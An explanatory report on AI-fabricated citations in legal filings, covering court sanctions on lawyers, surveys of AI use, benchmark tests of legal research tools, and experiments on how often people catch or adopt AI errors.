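Lawyers facing a sanction have a legal reason to plead haste or ignorance. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing a sanction under Rule 11, which generally means finding that the lawyer knew the argument was baseless or deliberately avoided finding out. An oversight is therefore a possible defence. The Kansas and New Mexico judges applied an objective standard, which rules out that defence, but they considered remorse when setting the penalties.

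How candidly a lawyer responds can affect the sanction. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Spares Attorney Sanctions For ChatGPT Use in F-1 Visa Suit* (2025) reports that a judge dropped the threat of sanctions after a lawyer's "candid and contrite" reply. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500, partly because she had not been forthcoming about her use of AI. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a federal prosecutor had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations and had then not been candid. It limited the sanction to a public reprimand only because he had already suffered professionally.

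These outcomes encourage lawyers to confess, but even a sincere confession can give the wrong cause. Seth took full responsibility under oath, but his account understated his use of AI. The two ChatGPT searches he described accounted for only eight of the eleven faulty items the judge listed in the brief. He also said that humans had written about 95% of the brief, but when the judge compared it with the corrected version, she found that AI had supplied every citation except the general ones on expert evidence.

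Some lawyers also exaggerate the checking they did. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Judge Katherine Polk Failla on Feldman, a New York lawyer who described his work as "database reconciliation procedures" involving "direct consultation of archival legal resources". Failla remarked that most lawyers call this "conducting legal research".

Statements are most believable when they hurt the person making them, as with Vahedy in *Lacey*. Desmarais admitted that he had known about hallucinations, and Nardacci used the admission as evidence of bad faith. Courts can also test whether a lawyer opened a cited case, since the errors show that nobody compared the brief with the decisions. They have much less evidence about why the lawyer didn't check. A lawyer who was ill, busy and overconfident may honestly give illness as the reason, and nobody else can say how much each factor mattered.

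### Surveys of how many lawyers and judges use AI

A Hawaii lawyer whom a court had fined $100 told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree. Surveys by LexisNexis, the company behind Lexis, also found widespread use. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals were using AI in mid-2026. Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026) reports that 406 of 411 respondents to a LexisNexis survey in mainland China used AI at work, and about 45% used only general-purpose tools.

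LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, and people interested in AI may be more willing to answer its surveys. The figures also depend on what counts as use. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports a much lower figure from an annual survey of law school alumni, which asked about regular use at work. A lawyer who tried a chatbot once could count as a user in the LexisNexis survey but not in the alumni survey.

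*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), the best survey of judges, used a random sample. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues worked on it with the New York City Bar Association. According to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), they contacted 502 federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than a quarter used it weekly or daily. The 60% figure could be off by about nine percentage points through chance alone, and by more if the 390 judges who did not reply use AI more or less than those who did.

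Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a third of the judges let their staff use AI, and that legal research was the most common use in chambers. Staff use matters here because an intern and a law clerk, not the judges themselves, had used AI for the faulty orders of Neals and Wingate. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes another report in which every judge used generative AI, but the researchers had chosen judges known as early adopters, so the report doesn't show how common AI use is in the courts.

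### Surveys of worry and checking

Lawyers who use AI do not necessarily trust it. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that 83% were concerned about errors and hallucinations, while one in ten depended on AI. In the UK survey, 81% said they were more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources, up from 70% a year earlier. That preference could lead lawyers to check less for misquotations and misrepresented authorities, which such AI can still produce. Lawyers who worry about errors do not necessarily check for them, as Desmarais showed, and none of these percentages measures how often lawyers open the cited cases.

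John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed law students rather than lawyers or judges. They asked 380 undergraduates in India, in an online questionnaire, how often they compared AI citations with recognised legal databases. On a five-point scale, the 160 students who had seen fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, and the 80 who had never seen one averaged 2.8. Of all the students, 52.6% said they checked only "sometimes", although 81.6% knew that citing invented cases in an Indian court could be punished as contempt.

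The researchers suggest that students start checking citations after a bad experience. It is at least as likely that students who already check are the ones who discover false citations. A student who never checks could receive dozens of them and truthfully report having seen none. The survey asked everyone only once, so it cannot separate the two explanations, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They also recruited whoever was available rather than a random sample, and students, unlike lawyers, do not sign court filings.

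Respondents may also overstate how much they check. Law students and lawyers know they are supposed to verify AI output, and "checking" can mean anything from clicking a link to reading the whole decision. Even an honest respondent may be wrong. Seth, for example, thought he might already have checked citations he had never looked up. Researchers could improve on these surveys by asking lawyers how many of the cases in their last brief they had opened, then comparing the answers with the research history that services such as Westlaw keep.

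## Tests of how often AI tools produce false legal citations

Researchers without access to first drafts can put legal questions to AI tools themselves and count the errors in the answers. Because they keep every answer, they also have the total that Charlotin's database lacks.

Published error rates range from under 2% to over 80%. Both the tools and the tests vary in quality, so a reader who compares two rates without knowing how researchers measured them can easily rank the tools in the wrong order.

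### How the design of a test changes its result

Researchers test each tool by asking it questions they have written or collected and grading the answers. Harder questions produce higher error rates, and a question about a famous Supreme Court case is much easier than one about a routine state ruling. Grading takes much longer if researchers check whether each cited case supports the answer as well as whether the case exists. They must also decide which errors count as hallucinations, and whether to report the share of citations that are false or the share of answers that contain an error.

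Measured hallucination rates can vary widely with the definition of hallucination. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered 350 questions and cited numbered legal provisions 5,140 times. An automated grader classed 53.2% of the citations as correct, 45.2% as real provisions that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as non-existent. The hallucination rate is therefore 1.6% if only non-existent provisions count, and 46.8% if misrepresented ones count as well. A three-person legal team checked the cited provisions individually and agreed with the grader's warnings in 91% of cases, so grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates.

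Companies that sell legal research tools have used the narrower meaning in their advertising. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, objected that a tool could meet this standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. They also noticed that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible answer that is completely false.

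In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and three colleagues described an early test in which they asked general-purpose models about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, while Magesh and colleagues, who include Dahl, give a range of 58% to 82%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

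For questions about a case's central holding, Dahl and colleagues asked each model twice and marked the answer as hallucinated if the two replies disagreed. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers by hand on Westlaw. The original method had marked 115 of the 300 as sound, but the manual check confirmed only 42 as sound. A model can give the same false answer twice, so consistent replies are weak evidence that the answer is right. For the same reason, a lawyer learns little by asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation, as Schwartz did in *Mata*.

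### The Stanford test of Westlaw and Lexis

Magesh and colleagues tested the claim that retrieval-augmented generation had solved the problem in commercial products. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so that they could not select questions that the tools got wrong. But they had already tried one question on a tool, and they reworded some during the test to get a more factual answer.

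| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A bar exam question, or a question about what a case decided |
| Law of a particular place or time | 70 | Whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to help with an employee's difficulty in commuting |
| Simple facts | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that government negligence can violate due process rights |

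The researchers judged separately whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, it is also well grounded. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is correct but "misgrounded". If it cites nothing, it is "ungrounded".

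The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement, even in a long and otherwise useful answer, or if it cited a source that did not support a key point. They counted refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, and the rest as accurate.

Three people graded the answers. A fourth then graded a sample of 48 without seeing the earlier grades and gave the same grade to 41. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.77. That is good for legal judgements of this kind, but seven disagreements in 48 are a reason to be cautious about small differences between products.

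The last column below is calculated from the others. It leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Legal research tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar rates in the "Hallucinated" column, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low because it didn't give a complete answer to most questions. When it did give one, it was wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. With about 200 questions, chance could move the overall hallucination rates by five to seven percentage points.

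All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered from memory. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4. The researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it less likely to answer "I don't know".

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that length explains a little under half of the difference in their error rates. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 31% of Westlaw's complete answers would have contained an error, rather than the 44% observed. Longer answers also take lawyers more time to check.

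### A false answer with a real citation

According to one Lexis+ AI answer, when a driver cannot produce identification, police may make a limited search of places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It also stated that the court in *Arturo D.* had upheld such a search without a warrant, and it cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353. *Lopez* is a real decision, but it overruled *Arturo D.*

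A lawyer would have had to read *Lopez* or look up *Arturo D.* separately to discover the error. Clicking on the citation would have led to a case with the right name, reference and subject. Checking whether a later court had overruled *Lopez* would not have helped, because the outdated case was *Arturo D.*

The researchers compared the false answers with the documents that each tool had retrieved, and sorted the likely causes. An answer could have more than one:

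- Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. When the researchers asked for a definition of the "moral wrong doctrine", for instance, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.
- Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's tool said that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in the game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant.

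A careful reader of the cited passage would catch the *Bragg* error. Poor retrieval can be harder to catch, because reading every case in an answer does not reveal a more important case that the tool missed. One Lexis+ AI answer described a question of employment law as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit. It cited the recent decision that controlled the question, but presented older lower-court rulings as if they left it open.

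In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool made a false statement based on a rule from an overruled or reversed case, without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases that KeyCite marks as no longer good law but left in the sentences based on them. If so, a lawyer could check every citation in the answer and still miss the statements most likely to be wrong.

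### The dispute over which product to test

The study's first version, released in May 2024, did not test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers instead tested its Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes a statement from Stanford that AI-Assisted Research was not yet generally available, although Thomson Reuters had already sold it to law firms.

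LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) argued that comparing Ask Practical Law AI with Lexis+ AI, which searches court decisions, was unfair. It also pointed out that the researchers had quoted Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, as saying that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Dahn was talking about the product they had not tested, and mainly about made-up cases and statutes.

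An example from the study strengthened the criticism. The researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, though she had joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and said she dissented because of her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which correctly replied that she had not dissented.

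Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for work it was not meant to do, and gave them access to AI-Assisted Research. The critics had been right about the choice of product. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

LexisNexis (2024) promoted Lexis+ AI with comparisons from the study's first version. The company's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what counts as a hallucination. He also said that LexisNexis had released an improved version of the tool in late April, after the tests.

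Dahn answered the expanded study in a post for Thomson Reuters. He wrote that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford results were worse partly because the researchers asked kinds of questions that customers rarely ask.

That objection is partly right, because questions about simple facts and questions with a false premise make up about a quarter of the test, and lawyers may rarely ask either kind. But these questions cannot explain most of the gap between 42% and 90%. The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, and they still hallucinated often on general research questions, including those from the bar exam. Dahn did not publish the company's questions or graded answers with the 90% figure, so outsiders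 cannot compare the two tests in detail.

Magesh and colleagues wrote that they wanted to find out whether RAG had eliminated hallucinations, and their results are strong evidence that it had not. They did not claim to measure the error rate in everyday use, and wrote that only the vendors know what customers ask. Their results therefore do not mean that a lawyer's next Westlaw answer has a 33% chance of being wrong.

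The two sides also disagree about how much the errors matter. Dahn said that lawyers can typically spot inaccurate answers quickly with the listed references and KeyCite. Magesh and colleagues responded to such claims that checking every statement and citation by hand reduces the time savings that make the tools attractive. The *Lopez* answer supports the researchers, since neither a quick click nor a KeyCite-style check of the cited case would have exposed the error.

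The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its tests date from March to May 2024, and the products have changed since. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing during the tests. Demir still cited the range of 17% to 33% in October 2026, which suggests that no equally detailed public test of the newer versions has replaced the study.

### A newer test that included lawyers

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares AI tools with lawyers, which the Stanford researchers did not do. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It also hired a law firm, whose lawyers had two weeks to answer and could use any source except generative AI.

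Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss helped supply about 200 questions with model answers. Vals AI collected the AI tools' responses in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client or colleague for 10%.

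The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal research tools between 78% and 81%. The legal research tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. ChatGPT, which could search the web, did better than the legal research tools on questions that required the most recent information.

These scores do not measure hallucination rates. An answer could lose accuracy points for leaving something out. The score for sources combined validity with strength, so either a fabricated citation or a weak one could lower it. The lawyers' lower score also does not show that they made more false statements. Their answers were shorter and may have left out points in the model answers, and the lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products did.

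Vals AI also let each company withdraw its product before publication, which is a bigger limitation. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public. Companies with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well legal research tools perform as a group. They provide no direct evidence about Westlaw or Lexis.

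### Court papers written by free versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested how models draft court papers, which is a different task from answering research questions. They started with real filings that contained AI errors and worked out prompts that could have produced those filings. They then gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees, with details of the plaintiff's finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

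The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked them for fabrications on CourtListener and Westlaw. Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones. Other courts had cited the median case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. A lawyer is less likely to recognise an obscure case, and free databases are less likely to contain it, so each citation takes more work to check.

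The obscurity of the cases cited does not by itself explain GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate. Models are trained on less text about obscure cases, which could make fabrication more likely, but the GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases of all, and one of those models had the lowest fabrication rate. The experiment does not identify another cause.

The prompts may make the rates higher than in ordinary use, because they all came from filings in which an AI tool had already made errors. But the count leaves out false quotations and misrepresented authorities, so the full error rate would be higher. The results also apply only to the free models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, conclude only that free and low-cost models are probably not improving at legal citation.

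### What web search and newer models change

Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models in the experiment could search the web. If they could not, a person using ChatGPT with search might get fewer fabricated citations than the experiment suggests. A test of 33 models on Thai law indicates how much difference search could make.

*NitiBench+* (2026) reports how often AI models cited Thai laws that do not exist or sections that real laws do not contain. Without a search tool, the best models almost never did so, but the models together produced 19,815 invented citations, mostly to nonexistent laws. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. A group of small Thai models still invented between 2.0% and 23.8% of the sections they cited, because they rarely or never used the tool.

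Extra legal training helped much less. One model that had it made up 11.1% of its citations when answering from memory, compared with 14.9% for the general model it was based on.

Thai statutes are probably an easier test of memory than American cases. A country has a limited number of statutes, and many documents quote the important ones, whereas American courts have issued a vast number of decisions with arbitrary volume and page numbers. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on American case law without search, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at finding or completing the exact citation. A model could fail by fabricating a citation, naming a different real case or declining to answer, so these scores don't show how often the models fabricated.

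Chen also told the models to say when they were uncertain, which reduced some confident fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate. Both results fit Kalai and colleagues' account of facts that follow no pattern.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in Liu and colleagues' experiment, got 90.3% of its citations right in the Colombian test. This was the best result of the 15 models, and the weakest model got 23.1% right. Across all 15 models, only a small share of the errors were invented provisions, and the weakest models produced them most often.

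None of these 2026 tests measured how often a current model with web search fabricates citations in an American brief. The 6.57% rate is for a free model from late 2025, and the best current models may have a lower rate.

### From one citation to a whole brief

A lawyer signs a whole brief, and one fabricated citation can be enough for a sanction. Even a low rate per citation can therefore mean a high risk per brief. If each citation has a probability *p* of being fabricated, the chance that it is real is 1 − *p*. If the citations are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* are real is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

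chance of at least one fabricated citation = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the two rates from Liu and colleagues' experiment:

| Citations in the brief | At 1.23% per citation | At 6.57% per citation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 29% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% |
| 50 | 46% | 97% |

The documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations, so a brief with 20 has more than most of them. The figures also describe unchecked drafts. A lawyer who looked up every citation would remove nearly all the fabricated ones, whichever model wrote the draft.

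The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because they tend to cluster. A model that knows little about a subject may invent several cases on it, and a user who keeps asking for more authorities, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, may keep receiving invented ones. In *Shahid*, none of the seven cases in the husband's response seems to exist. Other drafts may cite only famous cases and contain no fabrications.

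If the same number of fabricated citations is clustered in certain briefs, fewer briefs contain one. Suppose a model fabricates 30% of its citations in the fifth of briefs that concern obscure subjects, and about 0.7% in the rest. The average is still 6.57%, but only about 31% of 20-citation briefs would contain a fabricated citation, compared with 74% without clustering. In the extreme case, where the citations in each brief are either all real or all fabricated, the share would be 6.57%.

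A spot check is more likely to expose a problem when a draft contains many fabricated citations. A lawyer who looks up three of 20 citations at random has a 15% chance of finding the only fabricated one. If six of the 20 are fabricated, the chance of finding at least one rises to 68%.

GPT-5.1's 6.57% is a share of citations, while the 33% for Westlaw's tool is a share of answers, so the two figures don't show that free ChatGPT is five times more reliable. If each answer contained five citations, the formula gives about 29% of answers with at least one fabricated citation at a 6.57% rate per citation, before counting other errors.

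The studies' definitions of a hallucination differ even more than their units. Magesh and colleagues published ten examples of hallucinations by Westlaw's tool, including four in which it stated the opposite of what a court had decided. Liu and colleagues would have counted none of the ten examples, because every authority named in them is real.

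## Experiments on people checking AI output

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how often practising lawyers catch false citations planted in a draft. More broadly, Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that studies of legal AI measure how often the tools go wrong, but not how likely a reviewer is to notice. Measuring a reviewer's performance requires both the share of correct output they accept and the share of incorrect output they catch. Researchers have measured both for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics.

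It would not be hard to give lawyers an AI-drafted brief with a known number of invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, and to randomly assign their deadlines. No one has run this experiment so far, and the nearest evidence comes from law students who used legal AI tools and from people outside the law who answered puzzles with a chatbot's help.

### Defects that court staff missed without AI

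People also miss errors when no AI is involved, including at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff without a trial. The court's staff review up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is usually no opponent to find mistakes in the plaintiff's papers.

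*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. All the plaintiffs were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. California law requires them to prove, among other things, who has owned the debt and that the last payment was recent enough for them to sue.

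In 4% of the cases, the researchers found a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt that was too old. Inconsistencies in 10% of the cases should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct first. If the 4% rate holds for all 30,000 requests, the court wrongly grants more than a thousand judgments a year.

The researchers estimated from caseload and staff hours that the court's attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each case. The average file is 55 pages long. Lack of time is an obvious explanation for the missed defects, but the audit doesn't prove it, because nobody tested whether the same attorneys would find more with more time.

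Some of the smaller errors are also debatable. Three law students reviewed each case for the audit, spending about 14 minutes on it, and the majority view counted as correct. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa as in the Stanford test, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where they found any failures. The most serious finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that among 92 cases sampled because the plaintiff had requested a default judgment, six had defects that should have blocked it, and the court rejected none.

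### Law students with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues then built an AI assistant for this review and tested it on people. For each legal requirement, the software searches the case file, extracts relevant quotations and tables, and discards any that it cannot find in the original documents. It recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can click on a quotation to see the page it came from.

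As with legal research tools that use retrieval, the mistakes that remain are more like misrepresented authorities than fabricated citations.

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, which they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven requirements. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group.

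Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26% less time. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, which implies a little over four minutes per case instead of nearly six.

| Requirement | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | AI alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the debt is too old | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
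| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant made about 165 wrong decisions out of 1,428, and students with it made about 90, as calculated from the published percentages. But the number of real defects found rose only from 67 to 75 out of 89, counting a defect each time a student reviewed the case. Recall, the share of real defects found, rose from 75% to 84%. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, rose from about a third to a half. Recall is the relevant measure of whether reviewers catch errors,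 and its rise is based on a difference of eight defects.

### How often the students accepted the assistant's mistakes

The assistant was wrong on about 7% of the requirements, or roughly 100 times in the 204 reviews. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of these mistakes but sometimes over-relied on the assistant, meaning they accepted a wrong answer on a point they would have got right without it.

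The researchers estimated over-reliance by comparing different students, because no student reviewed the same case both with and without the assistant. Where the assistant's recommendations were wrong, they compared how many the aided students had corrected with how many of the same points the unaided students had judged correctly. The unaided students generally did slightly better. The difference was only a few cases for each requirement, but it appeared across requirements.

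Students using the AI also rejected some of its correct advice. If they caught most of its 100 or so wrong recommendations, they accepted no more than about 50, so their other 40 or so errors must have come from rejecting correct ones. This helps explain why having a person check the AI's work improved accuracy so little. Averaged over the seven requirements, the students with AI were right 94% of the time and the AI alone 93%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the students did slightly worse than the AI alone.

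The links to evidence may have helped the students catch mistakes, but every student with the Los Angeles assistant had them, so that trial cannot show how much difference they made. Worledge and colleagues included the links because earlier experiments had found that an AI's explanations of its reasoning can increase over-reliance, while evidence that users can check tends to reduce it. They also describe a trial with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut working time by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

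Even the unaided students seem to have been stricter than the court. They rejected eight of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, and the aided students rejected nine. The students had more than twice as long as the court's attorneys, and their website listed every requirement as a separate question, which the court's usual procedure does not. They also knew that their only task was to find defects. Without the assistant, they wrongly found a serious defect in 18% of the cases that had none, a mistake that would lead a court to reject valid requests.

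### Errors left in finished legal work

Students in the Los Angeles trial judged somebody else's paperwork, but other researchers have asked students to write legal documents with AI, which is closer to what the lawyers in the sanctions cases were doing. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such randomised trial, with 59 law students. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

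Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the exercise with newer tools and counted the hallucinations left in the work students handed in. The tools were Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model that works through a problem before answering. The companies provided free access but no money.

In one study, 127 students from two law schools each completed six assignments, such as a legal memo and a persuasive letter. They did two with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools raised the quality of the work on four of the six assignments. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six.

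Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that accuracy scores barely improved on any assignment and fell on one. The graders found 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview, three in work done with Vincent AI, and four in work done without either tool.

If every student finished, each of these counts comes from about 254 pieces of work. That is roughly one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview, one per 85 with Vincent AI and one per 64 without AI. The counts are too small to rank the three conditions with confidence. If hallucinations were equally common with o1-preview and without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

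It is also unclear how well the students checked, because a low count could reflect either a reliable tool or careful checking, as with filed briefs. The trial is stronger evidence that AI can make students' work look much better while hardly improving its accuracy. A supervisor who judges a draft by its organisation and clarity could easily trust it too much.

### When students revise with AI in 20 minutes

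Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues (Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen) published another trial in April 2026. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students first summarized a legal rule from a set of sources, and those who used AI did 50% to 70% better. Everyone then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's problem. The students who had used AI for the summary did better on this memo too.

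This result suggests that a lawyer can draft with AI and still understand enough to check the draft. But the researchers gave the students all five sources and up to 75 minutes to read them and write, whereas Schwartz, in *Mata*, had no real cases to read.

In the last step, every student had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, quotes the researchers' advice to avoid AI "under artificially tight time constraints or when cognitively fatigued".

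The advice is sensible, but the trial gives it only limited support. All the students had 20 minutes, so the results cannot show that more time would have helped. They also all used AI to revise, and some strong memos would probably have scored lower after any revision, because a high first grade can be partly due to luck that is unlikely to recur.

A chemistry course assignment at the University of Michigan came closer to testing citation-checking, although it had no comparison group. Students worked with AI on essays and were explicitly told to verify and correct the references, and many spent more than an hour doing so. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* says that fabricated references still remained in the final essays in 49% of student reports. The library suggests time pressure, overconfidence and lack of interest as possible reasons but does not separate their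 effects. The students had no legal training, but they knew which kind of error to look for, and a reference is about as easy to look up as a case.

### People who adopt a chatbot's wrong answers

Unlike these studies, the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) controlled when the AI was wrong. The 1,372 participants answered seven questions that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

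The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. These participants consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates over-reliance, because many of these people would have made the same mistake alone. Participants without the chatbot answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71% correctly when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. The drop from 46% to 32% is the better measure of over-reliance. When the chatbot was wrong, access to it reduced correct answers by nearly a third, even though participants did not consult it on almost half of those questions.

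People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave more wrong answers, so most had probably not noticed that it was unreliable.

The chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were the ones people already found appealing, much as the invented quotation in *Lacey* stated what experienced lawyers expected the law to be. Readers might be more likely to reject an answer that contradicts what they believe, but Shaw and Nave did not test such answers.

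Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the average participant's odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the average participant's odds. Lawyers might therefore do better than this sample on the same puzzles, though a lawyer who trusts a tool would still be at more risk than one who doesn't.

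### What a time limit changed

Many sanctioned lawyers say they were in a hurry, and the second experiment tests that explanation. Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each question and 257 people as long as they wanted. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen question.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 47% | 33% |
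| Consulted the chatbot when available | 54% | 50% |
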